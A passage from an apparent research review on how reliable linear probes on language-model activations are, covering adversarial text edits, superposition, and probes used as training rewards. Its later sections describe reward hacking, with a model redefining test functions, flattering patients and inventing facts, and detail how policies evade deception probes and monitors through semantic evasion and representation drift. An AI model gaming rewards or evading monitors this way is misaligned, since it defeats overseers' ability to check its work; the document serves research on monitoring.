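A real but fragile feature should predict well on ordinary data beyond the training datasets, where a wording shortcut would fail. The formulas don't separate the two, because they define usefulness relative to whatever data the researcher averages over. The honesty direction in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* is better explained as a wording shortcut than as a fragile feature. Its near-perfect AUC fell almost to chance on paraphrases, which were ordinary questions and not the result of a search for inputs that would break it, so it was never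 a good predictor outside its training wording. A convincing case of a fragile feature would be a probe that does well on many independent datasets and fails only on edits found by such a search.

### Where the comparison with images is weak

In images, a change of a few brightness levels counts as small because it is invisible and doesn't alter what the picture shows. Text has no equivalent, because two different texts are never indistinguishable, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper lists four constraints an edit might have to meet instead: keeping the meaning, staying grammatical, staying close in spelling, and not looking suspicious to a reader. An edit can meet some of these and break others. A "property-preserving" edit has to meet a different standard, which is to leave the classifier's correct answer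 unchanged. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the correct answer for a classifier that dates English prose.

The measured success of these attacks depends heavily on how strictly they must preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues examined two programs that fool classifiers of film and business reviews by swapping words for supposed synonyms. One program changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike", so a classifier that changed its verdict would hardly be making a mistake. People rated how well the edits preserved meaning on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "agree", and gave the two programs average scores of 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened one program's rules to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!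 A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, judged that 96% to 99% of the word-swap attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines Δ(x) exactly, by allowing every word in a text to change to one on a list of similar words. With the worst combination of swaps, a normally trained classifier got 8% of film reviews right. Adding altered examples to the training data raised this to 35%, and a method that limits the worst possible error over all the combinations raised it to 75%. The gap between 8% and 75% is what the theory of fragile features would predict, although the result depends on how interchangeable the listed words really are.

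Training can also change less in a linear probe than in an image classifier. An image classifier learns its own features, and adversarial training can push it to learn better ones. A probe is trained on a fixed model and can only reweight what the model already computes. If the activations contain no stable direction for harmfulness, choosing w more carefully will not produce one. But an activation with 4,096 entries may hold the same information several times over, so a probe might be able to swap a fragile direction for a stable one with little loss of accuracy. The fragility may also have a cause inside the model, such as the crowding of many features into overlapping directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes this crowding as the source of adversarial examples.

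### Probes on attacked pictures

The closest to a direct test is an exploratory experiment on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. The experimenters trained a classifier on CLIP's activations to recognise 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable. They also trained linear probes at each layer to detect simple concepts such as "yellow", "sphere" and "ovaloid". They then altered a picture of a lemon step by step until the classifier called it a tomato, monitoring the probes' outputs as they did so.

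At the last layer, the "ovaloid" score fell and the "sphere" score rose as the attack went on. The "sphere" score did not change at the first layer or in the middle of the model. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the "yellow" score did not change at any layer tested. This is what one would expect if the attack adds features of the target class and removes those of the original.

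This evidence is weak, though. The experiment was a qualitative look at a few images, and its attack targeted the classifier rather than the probes. The experimenters were also not sure that their probes measured the intended concepts. In their data, concepts such as "sphere" are correlated with particular fruits, so the "sphere" probe may partly detect tomatoes. The classifier also takes CLIP's output as input, so any successful attack has to make the late activations look more like a tomato's, whether it exploits a fragile feature or a bug. Distinguishing the two would require a comparison with attacks that don't transfer, which the experimenters had not yet run.

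### Do failures carry over from one probe to another?

Probes that different people train on different examples should fail on many of the same edits if the failures come from fragile features in ordinary text, but not if each probe has its own bugs.

The prediction doesn't require the underlying models to have similar activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analysed a score of the form w·φ(x), which is a linear probe without its constant, φ(x) being the activation. Take a second model whose activations are Q⁻¹φ(x) for some invertible matrix Q, and give its probe the weights Qᵀw. Its score is

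(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

so the two probes agree on every text, and any edit to the text moves both scores equally. A change δ made directly to the activations behaves differently. It shifts the first score by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a change that is ideal against the first probe has on average about 1% of that effect on the second, and is as likely to push the score up as down.

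Gupta and colleagues saw this pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Images altered to fool one network fooled the others about as often or slightly less often, while changes to internal activations mostly did not transfer. They report the same contrast for language models. Since a person editing text changes the input, a weakness shared by two probes could well be exploitable in both.

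The prediction that failures transfer between independently trained probes on language models appears to be untested. The closest evidence is in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, where a harmfulness probe trained on a base model still ranked requests well on its successors. But an AUC does not show which requests a probe gets wrong, and this result comes from one probe on related models. Even clear evidence that failures transfer would not rule out the shortcut explanation, because two probes trained on similarly flawed datasets would also fail on the same inputs.

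### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the two-entry example, the only probe that withstands every edit loses 14.6 points of accuracy on ordinary text. Adversarially trained image classifiers show a similar loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

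In language models, it is much harder to find a loss of ordinary performance from adversarial training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, adversarially trained three kinds of text-scoring model, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Like probes, their reward models compute the score with a linear layer on top of a language model, but the whole model is trained along with that layer. A combination of methods cut the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%, and the attacks needed nearly three times as many steps. The reward models' average performance on ordinary benchmarks went from 63.3 to 62.9, while that of the two kinds of search model they tested rose slightly.

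These models were still far from robust. Some attacks on the search models succeeded every time, both before and after the training, so training them to be more robust might reduce performance more. At the highest training strength, the reward model did do worse than the original on held-out preference data. Some of the performance losses that other researchers have seen may come from edits that preserved meaning poorly. Accuracy fell when Morris and colleagues used loosely constrained word swaps for adversarial training, but not when they used swaps that better preserved meaning.

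The one result on probes themselves is consistent with this. When David and colleagues retrained their probe on text with typing errors, it performed almost as well on clean text as before. Tested on one type of error at a time, it caught 93.8% to 98.0% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, leaving at most about 4 points unrecovered.

That partly fits the theory. Ordinary training did pick fragile directions, as in the example, but avoiding them barely reduced accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this. They described data on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists, so the small loss of accuracy doesn't refute their account. The typing errors were also random, whereas a feature counts as robust only if it stays predictive under the worst allowed edit.

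## The case that crowded representations make linear readings attackable

A probe's direction may be fragile because of how the model stores information. Language models seem to represent far more features (such as whether the text is in French or mentions a chemical) than their activations have dimensions. The features' directions must therefore overlap, so a probe aimed at one feature also responds slightly to many others. On ordinary text these small errors mostly cancel, but an edit that made them add up could change the probe's score a lot. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this crowding, called superposition, in very small networks and linked it to adversarial examples.

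### What a probe picks up from other features

Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and a strength aᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is the sum of all the features present:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Take a probe whose weights are the direction of feature j. Multiplying out v_j·h gives one term for each feature, and the term for feature j is just a_j, because v_j·v_j = 1. So the score, leaving out the constant, is

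v_j·h = a_j + Σ aᵢ(v_j·vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

Each active feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with the probe's direction, and the sum of these contributions is called interference. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, but a 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions.

A 4,096-dimensional space has room for far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound on the overlaps of random directions. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound gives a 99% chance that no two overlap by more than 0.13. A typical overlap is about 0.016.

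Suppose a harmless message has a harm feature of strength 0 and 64 other features of strength 1. Each of the 64 overlaps with the probe's direction by either +1/64 or −1/64. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by √64 × 1/64, or 0.125. If all the signs are positive, it shifts by 64 × 1/64, or 1, as much as a full-strength harm feature would add. With the threshold at 0.5, random signs would cause a false alarm about 4 times in 100,000, so a test on a few thousand ordinary messages would probably miss the problem. Someone choosing the features would need only 48 of the 64 signs to be positive to reach the threshold.

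Someone editing a real message has less freedom than this, because the words determine which features are active and a property-preserving edit can't change whether the request is harmful. The probe also doesn't have to point exactly along the harm feature. As Marks and Tegmark explained, logistic regression can tilt its weights away from features that interfere in the training data. With 4,096 weights, it could avoid 64 such features but not a million.

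The shift of 1 is the most that 64 such features can cause. In general, k active features of strength at most 1, with overlaps of at most μ, can shift the score by at most kμ. To keep that below a tolerance ε, the overlaps must be smaller than ε/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions must grow with k². Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of directions does much better if a linear probe must be able to read every feature, and that adding a constant and a threshold to the probes hardly helps. With non-linear methods, the number of dimensions needs to grow only roughly in proportion to k.

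*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a typical activation with 4,096 entries has enough for non-linear but not linear recovery. These figures are rough because the theorems leave constant factors unspecified and nobody knows how many concepts a model stores. They also apply to reading every concept accurately in every possible combination, whereas a model might give one important feature, such as harmfulness, a direction that overlaps unusually little with the others.

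In experiments on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained linear probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. With up to 500 concepts, the probes were about 83% accurate on the new combinations. A non-linear method that first learned the concepts' directions reached 92%, and one that was given the true directions reached about 97%. The activations therefore contained the information, but the linear probes couldn't fully use it. Shortcuts may account for part of the gap, because the target concept had always appeared in training with particular other concepts. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Google's Gemma 2 2B, the non-linear method beat linear probes by only 0.2 points. The theory predicts a larger difference when combinations of concepts are withheld from training on natural text, but no public benchmark does this yet.

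### Changing the amount of crowding

If crowding causes adversarial examples, changing the crowding should change how easily an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes three experiments that test this. Two used toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network can store more features when fewer are active at once, so the researchers controlled the crowding by changing how often features appeared in the data.

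They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with input changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. The attacks did more damage to networks that stored more features per dimension, except for a dip where the features lay in opposite pairs. With a different attack, from Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between crowding and vulnerability was about 0.99.

The other toy experiment tested the reverse effect, that of training for robustness on crowding. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained normally on equally sparse data. In the example the researchers examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their crowding would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters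 as well as their number.

The third experiment used ResNet18, a real image classifier. Nobody has a list of its features, so the researchers couldn't measure its crowding directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks meant to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few concepts from a long list. Activations from adversarially trained versions of the classifier were easier to reconstruct with a given number of concepts, which suggests less crowding.

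They also counted the active concepts in 100,000 images before and after attacks. At the last stage of the network, a strong, repeated attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack barely changed it. At earlier stages, both attacks raised it by at most about 40%. The large rise at the last stage fits the theory, because an attack that works by making many small overlaps add up should activate many concepts.

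The toy experiments are good evidence that crowding can cause vulnerability. The ResNet18 experiment is weaker evidence because it changed robustness and observed crowding, and the researchers had no way to change crowding and observe robustness in a real model. Its result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, it has fewer features to store, and its activations might be easier to reconstruct even if crowding never caused the vulnerability.

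### Predicting attacks from overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) controlled crowding more directly. In its artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a narrow layer. Since the researchers knew the rule, they could recompute the right answer after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged. Few experiments on images or text can check so exactly whether an attack changed the right answer.

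If the network has no non-linear steps, the overlaps determine the best attack. Let W be the matrix that compresses the input into the narrow layer, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions along which the network reads the correct class and the class the attacker wants. For a change of fixed length, the one that most raises the wanted class's score relative to the correct one's is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

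Attacks found by a standard search method closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. This match is weaker evidence that overlap matters than it seems, because in a linear network the formula gives the steepest direction, which a search would follow whether or not the features overlapped.

The results for different amounts of crowding say more. The table gives the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

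| Width of the narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. This suggests that a model could protect one feature even in a crowded layer, though it is unknown whether language models do this for harmfulness or truth.

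They also tested whether an attack on one network would fool another trained from different random starting weights. The attack worked on the second network 5% of the time when the classes' evidence was uncorrelated, 33% when classes appeared in correlated pairs, and 98% when a stronger pattern of correlations linked all the classes. The correlations made the networks arrange their features alike, and networks with the same arrangement have the same best attack. Probes on separately trained language models might therefore share weaknesses if the models learned from similar text.

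The idea was tested on photographs using several image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack meant to turn a truck into a car also changes the scores for horses and ships, and the overlaps between class directions should predict how. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100 dimensions. Two other network designs showed the same trend. A classifier without a narrow layer behaved similarly when strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, confined its activations to fewer dimensions.

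But widening the layer hardly made the classifiers safer. As the layer grew from two to ten dimensions, the average overlap between CIFAR-10 class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 58% to 89%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, so the wider classifier withstood attack on a slightly smaller share of the pictures it normally got right. Stevinson and colleagues present this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity. It is also evidence that crowding among the class directions was not the main reason these classifiers were easy to fool. Crowding in earlier layers could still be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it. The researchers conclude only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

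### Switching concepts in a language model

The nearest evidence from language models concerns sparse autoencoders. To decide whether a concept is present, an autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is too low. Each concept is thus a linear reading followed by a threshold, much like a probe. (In some versions only a fixed number of the highest scores survive, so a concept can also switch off because others have risen.)

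Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether changing a single token could switch these readings. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on texts that included harmful requests, news headlines and film reviews. They used an automated search to look for a token that would switch a particular concept on or off, or one that would change the whole set of active concepts.

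The search could switch over 60% of the selected concepts, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a concept off. The clear failures were attempts to turn on the concepts with the lowest scores, many of which probably never activate on any text. When the search targeted the whole set, one new token left only 20% to 30% of the originally active concepts active.

Replacing one word with a synonym, without a search, changed about 30% of the active set but never switched the selected concepts on or off. The interference formula predicts this difference between ordinary and searched edits, because an arbitrary edit disturbs many readings slightly, while a search finds the edit whose effects add up on one reading.

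The searched edits were less constrained than the synonyms, though, and some didn't preserve meaning. In one headline, "Google shares bounce up" became "Google shares estate up", and a concept related to the deleted word should switch off after an edit like that. The researchers also didn't measure how much the concepts' directions overlapped, so something other than overlap could have caused the switches. The rotation that typing errors produce at the altered token probably doesn't fully explain them, because the autoencoder read the activation at the end of a short phrase added after the text.

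Li and colleagues say the underlying model stayed stable, but they checked its output only informally. They asked the models what each sentence was about and compared the answers by hand. The new tokens rarely appeared in these summaries, although the summaries sometimes differed. This is some evidence that the models still understood the text, but it doesn't show that they would have answered or refused the original requests in the same way.

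They also applied linear probes to 600 altered texts for each model and dataset. The share of harmful requests that the harmfulness probes missed rose by 2.3, 0.8 and 0 percentage points on the three models. For the sentiment and topic probes, the largest increase was 4.5 points. So edits that switched narrow concepts usually left broad properties readable.

This is encouraging for harmfulness probes, but the searches did not target them. In 4,096 dimensions, an edit that moves the representation far along one direction will usually move it little along an unrelated one. A fair test would run the same search against the probe itself and keep only edits that leave the request harmful.

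### Errors on meaningful inputs

The evidence so far comes from attacks, and many of the attacked inputs were noise or odd wording. Interference should also cause some errors on sensible text that combines strongly overlapping features. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such errors without running the model on the combinations. They measured the overlap between the activations for separate concepts and predicted that the model would fail more often where the overlap was large.

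For a set S of feature directions involved in a question, their measure is

the largest value, over i in S, of (1/|S|) · Σ |cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)|, summed over every other j in S

where |S| is the number of directions. With just two directions, this is half the size of their overlap. The measure ignores signs, so it estimates how much interference is possible and not which way it would push.

They first tried it on small networks trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". The networks were less accurate on commands whose parts overlapped more. The researchers ruled out command length and how often the parts appeared together as explanations.

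They then used two-step questions. To answer "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", a model has to know that George Orwell wrote the book and when he was born. The researchers recorded an activation for each of the two simpler questions, subtracted the average for questions of the same broad type, and measured how much the two results overlapped. They included only cases where the model could answer both simpler questions. On Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. Averaging over groups removes noise, so the correlation for individual questions is weaker. Two other models gave similar results.

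The same measure predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, using the overlap between the English version of the fact and text in that language. It did better than a simple baseline for every language on the smaller Llama models, and for every language except Chinese on Qwen2.5 14B, possibly because that model had learned many facts directly in Chinese.

These results suggest that interference can also affect real networks given sensible inputs. In the worked example, ordinary inputs were safe because the signs were random, but some sensible combinations apparently overlap more than chance would predict. Lu and colleagues didn't change the overlaps to see whether accuracy changed, so two questions with similar activations may be hard to combine for some other reason. The errors were also in the model's answers rather than a probe's scores. A researcher could adapt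 the method to probes by measuring whether the harm direction overlaps with particular topics or languages, then checking whether the probe makes more mistakes on inputs involving them.

### Crowding or fragile features?

Superposition and fragile features could both contribute to the same failure, because one concerns how the model stores patterns in the data and the other concerns which of those patterns a probe relies on. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a feature may be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Under either explanation, a probe could do well on ordinary text but fail when someone searches for inputs that fool it, and similar training data could give different models the same weaknesses.

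If the probe uses fragile features, a successful edit alters patterns that predict harmfulness in ordinary text. Under the crowding theory, the edit may instead activate features that are unrelated to harm and affect the score only because their directions overlap with the probe's.

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, and the networks still learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Interference from unrelated features can't easily explain this on its own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that attacks activate overlapping combinations of features that are themselves useful. That is plausible, but it makes the superposition theory hard to distinguish from Ilyas and colleagues' theory, because the interfering features are then predictive too.

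Better decoding would more cleanly separate probe errors caused by interference between features from those caused by a fragile feature. Suppose a researcher could recover the exact strength of every feature from an activation. Reading the harm feature this way would remove errors caused by interference. If the adversarial edit had instead reversed the harm feature itself, the researcher would recover the reversed value and the error would remain.

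Nobody appears to have tested this directly on harmfulness or truth probes. A researcher would need to find edits that change a probe's score but preserve the property, list the features each edit activates, measure their overlap with the probe, and check whether those features predict the label in ordinary text. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious tool for finding the features, but they may not be accurate enough. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, where the true directions were known, the directions the autoencoders learned were often badly wrong, and replacing the encoders with a better decoding method did not fix them.

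## How much of a probe's error a policy in training can reach

A probe's errors matter more if a developer uses its score to train the model. The model then writes the text that the probe scores, and each update makes higher-scoring text more likely. Training may reach some of the probe's errors within a few dozen updates and never reach others.

### Training as a search

In reinforcement learning, the model in training, called the policy, writes responses and gets a reward for each one. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and a training program adjusts the policy's weights to make the responses with above-average rewards more likely. If a probe supplies some or all of the reward, training closely resembles an automated attack on the probe, and the attack can be very long. One experiment described below ran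 for 400 updates with 256 responses each, which gave the policy 102,400 scored attempts.

An attacker has to keep a harmful request harmful or a false statement false. A policy in training doesn't, so it can also raise its score by becoming more honest or less harmful, as the developer wants. But an attacker can try any string of tokens, while training only rewards text that the policy writes, so it is hard for the policy to learn to exploit an error that it would almost never trigger.

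### New text or new activations

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and s(y) the probe's score for it. The average reward is the sum of π(y)·s(y) over all responses. If an update changes both slightly, by Δπ and Δs, the average reward changes by about

Σ s(y)·Δπ(y) + Σ π(y)·Δs(y)

The first sum is the effect of writing different text, and the second is the effect of the same text getting a different score because its activations have moved. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) derive this split in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* for training on a model's internal features. It divides a probe's attack surface, the ways a policy can raise its reward without gaining the property the probe should track, into semantic evasion and representation drift. Semantic evasion is writing text that the original probe already misjudged before training.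 Representation drift is a change in the activations for the same text that moves the probe's score.

Which of these a policy can use depends on where the activations come from:

| What the probe reads | Can the text change? | Can the score of the same text change? |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the starting model | Yes | No |
| The policy, with the score used only as a number | Yes | Yes, as a side effect of other weight changes |
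| The policy, with weight updates calculated through the probe | Yes | Yes, directly |

How much of a probe's error a policy can reach also depends on how much information each reward provides. A yes-or-no flag provides at most one bit per response. A graded score also shows which of two flagged responses came closer to passing. Backpropagating through the probe provides far more information, because the gradient shows how to change each of the policy's weights to improve the score.

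When the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, the policy's weights don't affect how it scores a given text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a task-writing model this way so that the model can't raise its reward by shifting the activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also used a frozen copy to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false claims. After training, their reward probes identified successful corrections about as well from the policy's activations as from the frozen copy's, so the policy's activations had not shifted in a way that made the probes less accurate.

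Reading a probe on a frozen copy of the model does not limit how the policy's text can change. Fel and colleagues trained two chat models to avoid harmful answers, with a reward from a difference-of-means direction read on a frozen copy. Another model's ratings of harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. The original probe still worked, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85, down from 0.87 before training. But in longer runs of 400 and 1,000 updates, the models answered harmful prompts with moralising monologues or strings of refusals, and they answered only 40% and 58% of XSTest's safe prompts.

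Those long runs are an awkward example of semantic evasion, because a refusal is harmless and a harmfulness probe should score it that way. The reward left out usefulness, apart from a penalty for straying too far from a reference model's answers, so training against a perfect probe could have produced the same result.

Drift also occurs when the probe plays no part in the reward. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while a model trained on a coding reward. The unchanged probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used a probe for whether a problem could be solved from the information given. After training, the unsolvable problems scored above the original threshold on average, so the probe would have called most of them solvable, but it still separated the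 two kinds of problem with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. To show that a policy has adapted to a probe, researchers therefore need to compare it with a policy trained without that probe in its reward.

### What selection does to random errors

To calculate how much damage a probe's errors do when they have no pattern, suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.25, so the score has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118.

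The largest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the score by an average of 1.766 × 1.118, or about 1.97. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and for the same share of this increase. So 1.58 of the increase comes from quality and 0.39 from error.

Researchers measure how far such a selection has moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

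Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where Q(y) and P(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Picking the best of n responses gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which for 16 responses is about 1.84 nats. Training usually includes a penalty on this divergence, so it works somewhat like a budget.

With errors of this kind, choosing from more responses still improves quality, and four-fifths of the gain is real however many responses there are. Prasad and colleagues saw something similar when they used their probes to choose among corrections written by the original model. The share of successful corrections kept rising up to 256 candidates, the most they tried. However, the model that judged success, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also labelled the probes' training data, so this test could have missed any mistakes the probes had learned from its labels.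 They also acknowledge that further optimisation might make evading the probes easier than learning the behaviour.

### Errors that repeat

The calculation changes if the error comes from a pattern that the policy can repeat. Suppose 1% of the original model's responses contain a certain phrase, and the phrase adds 4 points to the score whatever the quality of the response. A policy that learns to use the phrase every time diverges from the original model by ln 100, or 4.61 nats.

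| Change to the policy | Divergence (nats) | Rise in score | Real | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, random errors | 1.84 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Best of 256, random errors | 4.55 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.63 |
| Always uses the phrase | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0 | 3.96 |

For about the same divergence, the phrase raises the score more than choosing among 256 responses does, and none of the gain is real. Yet the probe with this error would look better in an ordinary test, because the error is rare and so has a variance of only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the random errors.

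Once every response contains the phrase, the phrase no longer gives one response an advantage over another, and training can reward quality again. A trick does more damage when the policy can use it instead of doing the task, because a policy that cheats on a test gains no reward by solving the problem.

A probe can also do badly if its errors are occasionally enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose one response in a billion has an error of more than 1,000 points. If a policy writes such a response once in a thousand times, its average score rises by at least about 1 point, at a divergence of only about 0.013 nats. With a heavy tail, a policy can exploit still rarer and larger errors, so its score can rise without limit while the divergence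 shrinks towards zero, and a penalty on divergence can't prevent that. However, for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues proved that quality keeps rising as the penalty is relaxed, provided quality has no upper limit.

Without the independence condition, selecting for high scores can fail even when the error has light tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but it affects only mediocre responses. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for them doesn't improve quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to be light-tailed, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains why heavy optimisation has made quality worse in other researchers' experiments.

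For probes, heavy tails are probably a smaller concern than dependent or repeatable errors. A score converted to a probability can't go above 1, so no single response can have an enormous error.

Kwa and colleagues also give an example of an error that training would struggle to exploit. They ran an automated search for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with a usual score of 0.33. But the language model was so unlikely to write that sequence that producing it even 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

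### An experiment with three kinds of cheating

The most detailed evidence on how policies exploit real monitors comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on three tasks, each with a flaw that the model learned to exploit without any prompting:

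| Task | What earns reward | How the model cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | It redefines the function that runs the tests |
| Answering patients' questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | It agrees with the patient |
| Writing short biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of them that are true, and writing quality | It invents facts |

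Each set-up had ten runs, each with a different random seed that mainly changed the order of the training data. On the programming task, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs when nothing monitored it.

Wong and colleagues then added a monitor and subtracted 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned, from each response it flagged. One monitor was a probe trained on other datasets to detect deception from the policy's activations at layer 22 of 36. It passed each token's activation through a small neural network and combined the results with learned weights, so it wasn't linear. They chose this design after trying simpler probes, including logistic regression on the last token, which policies easily evaded as their responses grew longer. The other monitor was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which read the response and rated it for cheating.

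Neither monitor worked well. The policy still learned to cheat in most runs. With the probe, it also ended up solving slightly fewer problems than before training.

Wong and colleagues separated semantic evasion from drift by running the policy's responses through the original model and applying the probe to that model's activations. If the probe misses cheating there, the text alone is enough to fool it. Any difference between that score and the score on the policy's own activations is drift. In every run with the probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. The policy learned to cheat in ways that the original probe already missed, and drift began only after cheating had become common. Researchers who tested only the finished policy would see both effects and could easily conclude that drift had let the cheating start.

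Drift occurred in these runs even though the policy received only an ordinary penalty, with no updates calculated through the probe. The probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was concentrated around the monitored layer. Probe scores fell at layers 18 and 22, stayed the same at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

### Why random errors did less harm

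Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors. They flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct labels at random and used the resulting labels to penalise the policy. The simulated monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate matched or beat the real ones, both at preventing cheating and at preserving performance on the task. The 70% monitor therefore did at least as well as two monitors that had been more accurate in advance tests, the probe at 76% and the language model at 86%.

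Part of the explanation is that, with the 90% monitor, cheating earns less on average than an honest attempt. A successful cheat gets 3.5 points and a flag subtracts 3, so cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. By the stage when cheating usually emerges, an honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, including the penalty for false alarms.

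More generally, let r be the share of cheating that a monitor catches, f its false-alarm rate, and p the share of problems that the policy can solve honestly. With these rewards, honesty pays better when

r − f > 1 − p

For p = 0.35, r − f has to be more than 0.65. It is 0.80 for the 90% monitor and, going by the advance tests, 0.40 for the 70% monitor, 0.41 for the probe and 0.64 for the language model. By this measure, the policy's incentive to cheat was about as strong with the 70% monitor as with the probe, and stronger than with the language model. The 70% monitor still performed as well as the other two or better.

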